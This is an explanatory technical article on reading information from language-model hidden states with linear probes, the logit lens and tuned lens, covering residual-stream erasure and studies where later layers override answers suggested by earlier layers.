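# Reading suppressed knowledge from the upper layers of language models with probes

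## How layers build an answer and how probes read them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to find out what information the network holds at a given point in its computation. Probes are particularly useful for language models because that information may never reach the text the model produces. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a probe on its hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds after each layer, distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.964, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

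The probe read layer 18 of a model that has 28 layers, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). That is about 64% of the way up, at the top of the middle third and some distance below the upper layers next to the output. Before a model picks a word, it gives every candidate a numerical score, and the difference between the scores for YES and NO already separated the conclusions at 0.887. The probe did much better than the model's answers but only modestly better than these scores.

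### From tokens to an answer

These language models are transformers. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every token that could come next. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and represents each token position in the text by a list of 1,600 numbers, called the hidden state. The hidden state starts out encoding little more than which token is at that position, and 48 layers then add to it.

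Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, with learned weights that determine how much each position contributes. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the state they received:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

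The running sum is called the residual stream. The last hidden state equals the state at any earlier layer plus everything that later layers added. Information from a lower layer can therefore still be present at the top, unless a later layer cancels it.

The model's final step, the readout, turns the last state into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = unembedding matrix × normalised last state

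Normalisation brings the state's numbers to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix has one row of weights per token, and a token's logit is the sum of the state's numbers, weighted by that token's row. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1.

For a YES/NO question, two logits matter, and the difference between them is the margin. Both logits are weighted sums of the same 1,600 numbers in the model's state, so the margin is also a weighted sum, with weights equal to the YES row minus the NO row. Villuri and colleagues point out that when the model must choose between those two tokens, its answer is the sign of the margin. Reducing the state to one number can discard much of its information, and so can reducing that number to its sign.

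### Training and scoring a probe

According to Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers began fitting classifiers to the internal representations of language systems around 2015, at first to predict grammatical properties from word vectors. The term "linear classifier probes" comes from work on images. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. A probe has its own weights, and training it does not change the network's weights.

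Alain and Bengio trained probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The probes misclassified 99% of validation images at the input, 51% after the thirteenth of sixteen blocks and 31% after the last. They predicted the same categories as the network's own output layer, so the experiment did not test for hidden knowledge. Alain and Bengio were interested in why the probes improved with depth even though a layer can only preserve or lose information about the photograph. The probes improved because the layers put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file's raw code. Both contain the information, but someone who has to recognize the lion in time to run needs the photograph. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that information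 is missing, since the information may be present in a form the probe cannot read.

For a property with two values, such as valid or invalid, a linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the weighted sum. The constant b shifts the total. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total z into a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the property holds.

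To train a probe, researchers run the model on labeled examples and save the hidden state at a fixed token position after each layer. Villuri and colleagues used 600 logic problems, each with a true conclusion and a copy made false by a single edit, which gave 1,200 states per layer. They fitted the probe's weights w and bias b to make its predicted probability p high for true conclusions and low for false ones. The standard loss is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, plus a penalty for large weights. Alain and Bengio point out that this kind of fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

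A probe is scored only on examples outside its training set. A hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of a thousand examples, even a meaningless one. The choice of test examples also matters. The 600 problems came from 30 logical structures, each written about 20 topics, so a random split would have put the same structure in both the training and test sets. Villuri and colleagues instead held out each structure in turn and trained on the other 29.

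Trying all 28 layers on the test examples and reporting the best one overstates the result, since some layer will score highest by luck. Villuri and colleagues chose the layer using only the training structures, and picked layer 18 in all 30 rounds. Even with such care, the score in Belinkov's formal definition depends on the probe and the probing data as well as the model, which is why later researchers added controls such as scrambled labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that early work often lacked these controls.

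Most scores in this field are AUCs. The AUC is the share of all possible pairs of one positive and one negative example in which the positive example has the higher score, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a cut-off. A model whose margin is always above zero will always answer YES, so its accuracy on a balanced test will be 50%, but its AUC will still be above 0.5 if its margins tend to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones.

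A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, yet it can find information in a deep, nonlinear network. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that this follows from the architecture. The readout is linear, and so is the part of attention that carries content between positions, so any feature that passes through them must lie along fixed directions in the state. To test this, Saurez, Lee and Har trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and gave it a nonlinear readout. The model's own output reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the states feeding that readout reached about 20%. In some other training runs, the network happened to arrange its numbers in a regular circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded. The model is tiny, and the theorem guarantees linear directions only for features that some linear part of the network reads.

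### Logit lens and tuned lens

A probe needs labels, so somebody must already know the right answers. In 2020, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced a method that needs no labels, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT*. It takes the hidden state from an earlier layer of GPT-2 and applies the model's own readout to it, as if the remaining layers had added nothing.

logit lens at layer ℓ = unembedding matrix × normalised state at layer ℓ

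In the lowest layers, the lens often produced nonsense. Higher layers gave words of the right general kind, then better guesses that were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. After "model with 175", the lens first gave "million" and ended on a comma, while the actual text continued with "billion". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which early layers promote frequent tokens as guesses and later layers revise more than 80% of them.

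The lens works because every layer adds to the same stream, which tends to keep the numbers in the same coordinates. But as nostalgebraist noted, a model could rotate its coordinates at every layer and compute exactly the same output, and the lens would show gibberish. The lens can also miss information that is present in a form that does not look like a next token. In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low under the lens until the very last layers. The model must have carried some trace of it all along. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10.

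On other models the logit lens did worse. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32 in their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M the lens's top token was often just the input token again, in more than half of the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction before the readout:

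tuned lens at layer ℓ = logit lens applied to (A·h + b)

Each layer has its own matrix A and constants b, which translate that layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities.

The tuned lens differs from a probe in its training target. A probe learns to predict an external label, such as whether a conclusion is valid, while the tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, right or wrong. Belrose and colleagues see this as an advantage, because training does not reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. But it is a drawback when looking for suppressed information. If the model is going to answer YES to an invalid conclusion, a perfect tuned lens would show YES from the lowest layer where that answer can be predicted.

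*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when a prompt required unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. The researchers proposed a Jacobian lens, which measures how small changes to the state at one layer shift the final states, averages the effect over a thousand prompts, and uses that average to translate the layer's states into the final layer's terms. In one demonstration, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", neither of which was visible in the output probabilities. In the last few layers, it switched to the next piece of the word the model was copying. A trained probe might still find the seven in those layers, since the switch concerns only the tokens that the lens ranks highest.

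### A two-number example

A hypothetical model has hidden states that consist of two numbers. For four questions, its last states are (3, 1), (2, −1), (3, −1) and (2, 1). The first number is the margin of Yes over No, and the second is positive exactly when Yes is the right answer. A probe with weights (0, 2) and b = 0 gives these states scores of 2, −2, −2 and 2.

| Last state | Margin | Output | Right answer | Probe's p for Yes |
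|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | Yes | No | 0.12 |
| (3, −1) | 3 | Yes | No | 0.12 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |

The model outputs Yes in all four cases. Of the four pairs of one Yes case and one No case, the margin ranks one correctly, ranks one wrongly and ties on two, for an AUC of 0.5. The logit lens gives the same margins of 3, 2, 3 and 2, because at the last layer it is the model's own readout. The probe ranks all four pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1.

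A researcher would have to find those weights from data. Suppose the training set is the first two states. They differ by 1 in the first number and 2 in the second, so the fitted probe weights the two numbers 1 to 2. It still classifies the other two states correctly, although a third of its weight is on the first number, which differs between the training examples only by coincidence.

If the readout instead computes the margin as the first number plus half the second, the margins become 3.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5. The output is still Yes every time because every margin is above zero, but the margin's AUC rises to 0.875 because the property now affects the logits. Qwen3-0.6B, which always answers YES and has a margin AUC of 0.887, resembles this second version much more than the first.

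### Present, suppressed, used, known

The probe's AUC of 1 shows that the information is present in the sense that a linear reader can decode it. But we can't tell from the four final states whether something causes the information to be left out of the answer. The readout may never have had any weight on the second number, or a middle layer may have moved the margin towards the right answer before an upper layer pushed it back. To call the information suppressed, we would have to find the later computation, instruction or training that keeps it out.

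Researchers train the probe separately, after the model has been trained, so a high score shows a correlation between the model's states and the labels. Belinkov stresses that this leaves open whether the model relies on what the probe found. An intervention can test whether it does. If we flip the second number from 1 to −1 and compute the output again, neither the margin nor the output changes under the first readout. Under the second, the margin falls by 1, though the output remains Yes. Even the first result would not prove that a real model doesn't use the number, because attention at later positions could still read it from earlier layers and use it to produce a later word.

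Whether the model knows the answer depends on the definition of knowing. Villuri and colleagues use a deliberately minimal one, in which a model knows a property at some layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from the hidden state there, and expresses it to the degree that the model's answer predicts it. Under this definition, information counts as knowledge if it is present in a form the probe can read. Most people would also require the information to be about the property itself, not something that happens to accompany it. The logic test shows how well a probe can score without such information. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, leaving nothing for a conclusion to follow from, a probe on the model's states still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises in place. Much of its success came from the conclusions themselves, since a negated sentence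 often sounds less plausible whatever the premises are.

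## Whether lower-layer information survives in upper layers

The probe that separated valid from invalid conclusions in Qwen3-0.6B read layer 18 of 28, so its score doesn't show whether the information survives to the last layer. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the information should persist by default, but the ten remaining layers can cancel it or make it harder to read.

### Adding, blurring and erasing

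Suppose a lower layer writes 3 units in one direction of the state when the right answer is Yes, and −3 units when it is No. Later layers then add 10 units in a perpendicular direction. For a Yes question, the state goes from (3, 0) to (3, 10). Its length grows from 3 to √109, about 10.4, so the first signal's share of the length falls from 1 to 3/√109, about 0.29. The signal then has less influence on the logits, because the model scales the state to a standard size before the readout. But a linear probe with weights (1, 0) can still read it, giving 3 for every Yes question and −3 for every No question, for an AUC of 1.

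For a Yes question, a later layer can remove the signal by writing −3 to the first number, which leaves (0, 10). For a No question, it would have to write +3. If it wrote −3 every time, the first number would be 0 for Yes and −6 for No, and a probe could still separate the two with a different constant b. To erase information, a component therefore has to read it and write its opposite.

Later layers can also blur a signal without targeting it. Suppose that for each question they add an unrelated amount in the first direction, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. The same probe's AUC falls to 0.92, or to 0.76 if the standard deviation is 6.

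In real models, the length of the state grows with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) also compares the direction of each layer's write with that of the state it enters, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. It interprets values near 0 as new features, negative values as erasure and positive values as strengthening. The similarity was close to 0 in the first layer, negative in most of the other layers in the first half, and became positive around the middle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found a similar change of sign at about the same relative depth across model sizes.

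On this reading, the upper layers erase the least. But the measure compares a layer's write with the whole state, and most of the state may be unrelated to the property we care about. Suppose the first coordinate is the signal for Yes, and a layer adds (0, −4) to the state (3, 10). The cosine similarity is −0.96, which counts as almost pure erasure, but the signal is still 3, and its ratio to the state's length has risen from 0.29 to 0.45.

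### What later layers cannot add

A model computes each upper state from lower states at the same position and earlier ones. Information theory sets a limit on what such a computation can achieve, the data-processing inequality. If T is a property, R is a set of hidden states and f is any function, then

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which seeing the states reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about T. R has to include every position that the upper layer can draw on, because attention moves information between positions. The state at the last position may gain information from earlier positions between layer 10 and layer 20, but the layer-10 states at all those positions together already contained it.

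This also holds for facts that the prompt doesn't mention. When a model names the capital of France, it gets "Paris" from its weights, which are the same for every prompt and so count as part of the function f. An ideal observer that knows all capitals needs only the word "France" to determine the answer.

In theory, the upper layers lose almost none of the information in the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a transformer almost surely gives different prompts different final states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and real-valued weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and it holds after any finite number of training steps. They also compared 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two with the same state at any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B,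 the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. Their algorithm for reconstructing a prompt from the states at all positions of a single layer recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without error.

The distances grow partly because the states themselves grow. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found that the separation between prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models stays roughly stable across layers once the states are rescaled for length. Rounding the states to 8 bits per number produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits made a few prompts coincide, mostly in deeper layers.

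If no two prompts produce the same last state, an ideal observer can recover the prompt from that state and deduce anything that follows from it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the states of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. By the same argument, the last state of Qwen3-0.6B contains the information needed to determine whether a conclusion is valid. The printed question contains it too, so we learn nothing about the model from survival in this sense.

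Pimentel and colleagues also showed how far real probes fall short of ideal observers. They trained deep, nonlinear probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages. In six of the languages, the probes got no more information from BERT's states than from fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence. In theory the states can't contain less information than the words alone, so the shortfall came from the probes and the limited training data. They concluded that research should focus on how easily a probe can extract information, but left open how to measure that.

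### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed such a measure. It starts with a choice of readers, for example all linear probes, and asks how much the best of them gains from seeing the state:

usable information = uncertainty without the state − uncertainty with the state

The uncertainty is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the reader assigns to the right answer. For a property that is true half the time, a reader without the state does best by assigning 0.5 to each answer, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the best linear probe assigns 0.9 to the right answer every time, its uncertainty is −log₂ 0.9, about 0.15 bits, and the usable information is the difference, about 0.85 bits. If we allow every possible reader, the measure becomes mutual information again.

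Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information with an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computing time could decrypt it, so for that reader it contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can get almost none from it. Decryption therefore increases usable information, although processing a message can never increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, since the computation only makes existing information more usable.

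A layer can also turn information that a linear probe can read into a form that it can't. Suppose the lower state is (3, 10) or (3, −10) for Yes and (−3, 10) or (−3, −10) for No. The sign of the second number depends on something unrelated. If a later layer flips the sign of the first number whenever the second is negative, the Yes states become (3, 10) and (−3, −10), and the No states become (−3, 10) and (3, −10). No linear probe can now separate Yes from No, provided all four cases are equally common. A probe that multiplies the two numbers still gets every case right, because the product is positive for Yes and negative for No.

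An estimate of usable information from held-out examples can fall below zero, even though the true value can't. A probe that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer half the time and 0.1 the other half has an average loss of 1.74 bits, which is 0.74 bits worse than a probe that ignores the state. A low estimate may therefore only mean that the researchers had too few examples to train a good probe.

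### What three vision-language models keep

The most detailed evidence on what reaches the last layer comes from models that answer questions about images. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and LLaVA-7B. They showed each model an image, asked whether it contained a certain object and requested a one-word reply. A yes/no answer requires very little of the information in an image, so the models could in principle discard most of it before the last layer.

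They used 2,400 computer-generated images with three to ten simple objects each, such as "gray rubber cube", as well as everyday photographs. They also made blurred and noisy copies, which pushed the models from "Yes" towards "No". For each question, they recorded numbers from the computation of the first answer token at several levels:

- the hidden state after each layer;
- the tuned-lens trajectory, which consists of the lens's logits for "Yes" and "No" at every layer;
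- the highest final logits, in sets that ranged from just "Yes" and "No" to fifteen times the number of layers.

They then trained linear probes to predict properties of the image from each set of numbers. They put all questions about an image and its noisy copies in the same data split, so the probes could not succeed by recognising an image from training.

The results for Llama-3.2-11B on the computer-generated images are typical. L is the number of layers (between 33 and 41 for the three models), so 2L is roughly 70 to 80 logits and 15L is roughly 500 to 600. The first four rows give accuracy, averaged so that each category counts equally. The last row gives the average error in counting the other objects, so lower is better.

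| Property | Guessing | Hidden state, best layer | Yes/No trajectory | Yes/No final logits | Top 2L final logits | Top 15L final logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's color | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Object's material | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Object's size | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Object's position | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
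| Number of other objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.78 | 1.18 | 0.88 |

The final logits for "Yes" and "No" contain almost nothing about these properties. The trajectory, which has two numbers for each of the L layers, contains a good deal more. The top 2L final logits contain about as much as the trajectory, although they all come from the last layer. Probes on the top 15L logits nearly match probes on the best hidden state.

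Some of these properties were part of the question, so a model given "Is there a blue sphere?" can retain the color without using the image. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore scored properties in the question separately from the others. The probes predicted both kinds from the final logits, but did better on those in the question. The number of other objects is a cleaner test because no question was about it. The wording may still help a little, since an object needs a longer description when there are more objects to confuse it with. But 73% of the descriptions had exactly two words, so their length can't explain how the probes predicted the number with an average error of 0.73 objects.

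In the photograph tests, probes predicted whether a person was present when the question was about something else. For Llama-3.2-11B, the probe on the best hidden state had an accuracy of 0.93. The probe on the top 13L logits reached 0.90, while the one on the "Yes" and "No" logits alone reached 0.50, no better than chance. The question itself may have helped the probes, since a photograph of a skateboard is more likely to include a person than one of a zebra.

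Image noise, by contrast, changes the answer, so it should affect even the "Yes" and "No" logits. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe probes as predicting the noise from these two logits with high accuracy, but the results for the computer-generated images are modest. On those images, the probes identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.51 in Llama-3.2-11B and 0.37 in Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing gives 0.33.

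The hidden-state column reports the best layer, which was always an intermediate one, so its accuracy is only an upper bound for the last layer. In an appendix, Fedzechkina and colleagues compare the layers and find that the last typically performs about as well as the best. The logits support this. Each logit is a weighted sum of the normalised last state, so a linear probe on the logits is also a linear probe on that state. If the top 15L logits predict the object's color with an accuracy of 0.78, the information must be linearly readable from the last layer. By contrast, tuned-lens logits at intermediate layers almost always predicted the image's properties much worse than the final logits did.

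This leakage also matters for privacy because some commercial services reveal the 20 highest logits for each answer. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid all but those 20, probe accuracy for color fell from 0.75 with the top 2L logits of Llama-3.2-11B to 0.33, still well above chance. In a separate test on two properties, probes trained on as few as 100 queries did better than chance.

For text, too, the best layer is usually an intermediate one. *Layer by Layer* (2025) used hidden states as input for a standard set of text-comparison and classification tasks, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage was between 2% and 16%, so the last layer was still quite useful.

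### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught a model in the act of erasing. They studied GELU-4L, a small transformer with four layers and hidden states of 512 numbers. To track what happens to a component's output after it enters the stream, they defined the projection ratio:

projection ratio = (state · output) / (output · output)

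The dot stands for the same weighted sum as in a linear probe, with the output's numbers as the weights. In the earlier example, where the output is (3, 0) and the state is (3, 10), the ratio is 9/9 = 1, so the output is still fully there. If a later write changes the state to (0, 10), the ratio is 0. Unlike the share of the length, the ratio doesn't fall just because other layers add something perpendicular to the output.

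On 300 text samples, the ratio between the amount of one first-layer attention head's output still present and the amount it originally wrote stayed at about 1 through the second layer. The ratio dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention block. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output, and together they removed 90.7% of it.

To test whether the six heads were responding to the first head, Janiak and colleagues subtracted the first head's output from the values that the six heads read, but left it in the stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91. So the six heads do read the signal and write its opposite, as the numerical example requires. This may happen because the stream has limited room, and removing an output that other components have already used makes space for new ones.

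The experiment does not show that information disappeared. Janiak and colleagues trained no probes, and another component may have copied the content into a different direction before the six heads removed the original. Much of the erased output may also have been the same for every text, and removing a constant loses no information. The first head's direct contribution favored the token "bottom" over "top" after a sentence about a cupboard, and it still did when the head received unrelated text. This result is also for one head in a tiny model, and they picked that head because its results were the most interesting.

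Erasure also makes methods less reliable if they apply the readout directly to an early component's output, because they ignore later changes to that output. In GELU-4L, the erasing heads cancelled on average about 61% of the first head's apparent effect on the difference between the model's top two tokens.

### Declines near the output

*How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is an early layer-by-layer study of larger models. The researchers gave Llama 2 Chat models a passage that stated the password of the president's laptop, followed by a question about it. They used four passwords, with 100 passages for each, so a probe could recover at most 2 bits of information. They then estimated how much of this information a linear probe could use at the last token of the question.

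In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, the estimate was close to zero for the first 25 layers. It rose to 1.87 bits in layers 50 to 54, around the boundary between the middle and upper thirds, and fell to 0.95 bits in the last five layers. When five irrelevant passages followed the password, the estimate fell to 0.43 bits at the top and below zero in layers 20 to 39.

Ju and colleagues concluded that models mainly encode this kind of knowledge in upper layers, which fits the 7B and 13B models better than the last layers of the 70B model. The 70B model could still use the password despite the decline in those layers. It gave the right one 98% of the time when no irrelevant passages followed, and nearly always even when they did. The answer need not begin with the password, and when the model is about to write it, attention can still retrieve it from the middle layers at earlier positions.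 The probes also had only about 320 training examples for states with thousands of numbers, which is likely to make their estimates too low.

A stronger case of late decline comes from robotics. *From Recovery to Drop-off* (Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou, 2026) compared Molmo2-ER, a 36-layer vision-language model, with MolmoAct2-LIBERO, a version of it trained further to control a robot. The two have the same architecture, so they can be compared layer by layer. The probes predicted how far each point in an image is from the camera. Each probe had 41.8 million weights and was much more powerful than a linear probe. The score was the share of pixels for which the predicted distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the target. The targets came from another model that estimates distances from images.

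In the original model, the score was 0.712 after the first layer, fell to 0.663 in the ninth and rose to 0.752 after the last, so the upper layers made distance easier to read. The robot model scored lower at every layer, and over its last eight layers the score fell from 0.629 to 0.506, its lowest value at any layer.

Hackett and colleagues then deleted the writes of three layers at a time and trained a new probe on the last state. Deleting the MLP writes of the last three layers raised the robot model's score from 0.506 to 0.584, while deleting the attention writes of the same layers raised it only to 0.537. In the original model, deleting the MLP writes raised the score only from 0.752 to 0.767. Training for robot control had evidently changed the late MLP blocks so that their output interfered with information about distance.

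The score of 0.584 is close to the 0.576 that the robot model had just before those three layers. We would expect this if the deletion mostly prevented new damage. It did not restore what the lower layers had already lost in training. The experiment covers one pair of models, with a single run for each deletion. The robot model outputs movements, so it does not state a distance that could be compared with the probe's.

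The original model also has a signal that is harder to read because of what surrounds it. Hackett and colleagues trained probes on the sum of the MLP writes, without the initial image and word representations or the attention writes. These probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for most of the model, compared with 0.66 to 0.75 for probes on the full state. They suspect that the initial representations are large enough to drown out the signal. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the full state was 100 to 1,000 times as large as any single MLP write, and near the top it was still more than 10 times as large.

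## When upper layers override an earlier answer

Later layers can change a model's answer as well as make information harder to read. In some experiments, the logit lens shows the right answer becoming more likely in the middle layers, but the model then outputs a wrong one.

### Wrong labels in the prompt

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt carried out the founding experiment in *Overthinking the Truth* (2023). They used few-shot prompts, which contain solved examples before the actual question. Each example was a text followed by a category label, such as a film review followed by "Positive" or "Negative". In the misleading prompts the labels were consistently wrong, so every positive review was labelled "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". The experiment covered 14 classification datasets, with tasks such as detecting hate speech or sorting news by topic, and 11 models with 410 million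 to 20 billion parameters.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, was 28 percentage points less accurate after 40 wrong examples than after 40 correct ones. It was following the wrong examples and not just making random errors, since in tasks with more than two categories it became about twice as likely to choose the particular wrong label they suggested. These accuracies correct for a model's general preference for one label. In a two-way task, an answer counts as right if the right label's probability is above its median for the whole dataset.

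Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens after every layer. In the lower layers, accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples. It diverged sharply at what they call the critical layers, after which it tended to rise with correct examples and fall with wrong ones. The critical layers were 13 to 14 of 28 in GPT-J, 9 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B, 13 to 17 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and 10 to 13 of 44 in an instruction-tuned GPT-NeoX-20B. These are all in the lower or middle third of the model, so the override starts well before the upper layers.

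Halawi and colleagues zeroed what later layers add to the residual stream to see which components were responsible. Removing all of these additions gives the same result as applying the logit lens after the last remaining layer. The table shows average accuracy with wrong labels. Standard errors are about 1.5 points.

| Model | Cut after layer | Full model | No later layers | No later attention | No later MLPs |
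|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

GPT-J gains 10 points of accuracy, almost all from removing attention. GPT-NeoX's gain is smaller than the standard error, and its cut is the only one of the three that isolates the upper third of the layers. Even in GPT-J, the later layers account for less than half of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples. With correct examples, its accuracy was 64.0% at layer 16 and 65.5% for the full model, so the gap grew from 16 points at layer 16 to 28 at the output.

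The model might have learned a new naming scheme in which "Negative" means positive. Halawi and colleagues tested this on film reviews by replacing the two labels with "A" and "B". With wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, the logit lens beat chance at intermediate layers for the original labels but not for the letters. The earlier answer therefore depended on what the label words mean. It also depended on the prompt format, since accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in only 10 of the 15 formats they tried for film reviews.

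### Raising the wrong answer and lowering the right one

Since attention caused almost all of the damage that GPT-J's later layers did, Halawi and colleagues looked for individual heads that copy wrong labels. Researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came after it. A false induction head would find earlier examples of the same category as the new text and copy their wrong label. To find such heads, they computed a score for each one:

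score = attention to labels of same-category examples − attention to labels of other examples / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose there are three possible labels. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-category examples and a total of 0.2 on the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels of all three categories scores 0.

Halawi and colleagues picked the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, using only a toy task in which the model sorts words such as "beet" into vegetables, sports and animals. Setting these heads' outputs to zero narrowed the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and with wrong ones by 38.9% on average over the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads barely narrowed it. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points when the selected heads were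 removed.

Under the readout, the outputs of the five heads favored the wrong label over the right one by an average of 6.5 logits, compared with −0.04 for random sets of five heads. The 6.5 figure overstates how strongly the heads favor the wrong label in the running model, because Halawi and colleagues normalized each head's output separately, whereas the model normalizes the whole sum. Most of the accuracy gap remained after they zeroed the heads. Other components may contribute to the gap, and zeroing a head can itself disturb the model if the head's usual output is far from zero.

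A component can also change an answer by lowering the right token's logit. Each neuron in an MLP block writes a fixed direction, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Leaving normalisation aside, its direct effect on a token's logit is

change in logit = activation × (neuron's output weights · token's unembedding row)

A suppression neuron mainly lowers the logits of some set of tokens. If Yes has a logit of 5 and No has 3, a neuron that lowers Yes by 3 reverses the answer, but one that lowers both by 3 leaves the margin at 2. Suppression in the upper layers can therefore just remove poor candidates. It overrides an answer only if it lowers the leading token's logit by more than its rival's.

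Attention heads can shift the margin in the same way. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models examples from which to work out an unknown arithmetic operation. In the corrupted prompts, one example used a different operation. When the corrupted example made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, 81% of the wrong answers followed that example, although correct examples outnumbered it by up to seven to one.

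Jiao and colleagues measured how much each head favored the right operation over the corrupted one, and how far this preference fell when they introduced the bad example. The heads with the largest drops, which they call susceptible heads, were mostly in late layers. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, two prominent ones were in layers 30 and 31. Masking the top five heads improved accuracy under corruption by a relative 10.3% in Qwen3-0.6B, but by only 1.6% in Qwen3-4B and 1.3% in Llama-3.1-8B. Masking random heads made accuracy slightly worse. The measure compares two logits, so a large drop can mean that a head lowers the right operation's logit, raises the wrong one's, or both.

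### Erased or merely outweighed

After the override, the last state could still contain the earlier answer, outweighed by a larger signal for the wrong label, or the later layers could have erased it. The logit lens can't distinguish these cases because it shows only which label is ahead. Probes might have found the earlier answer where the lens did not, but Halawi and colleagues didn't train any.

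Suppose the first number in the last state is 3 for a positive review and −3 for a negative one. Copying heads write 5 to the second number if the examples suggest "Positive" and −5 if they suggest "Negative". The margin of "Positive" over "Negative" is the sum of the two numbers. In a second version of the model, later layers also erase the first number. The examples' labels are random, so the four combinations of review and suggested label are equally common.

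| Review | Examples suggest | Outweighed: state | Margin | Erased: state | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | (3, 5) | 8 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Positive | Negative | (3, −5) | −2 | (0, −5) | −5 |
| Negative | Positive | (−3, 5) | 2 | (0, 5) | 5 |
| Negative | Negative | (−3, −5) | −8 | (0, −5) | −5 |

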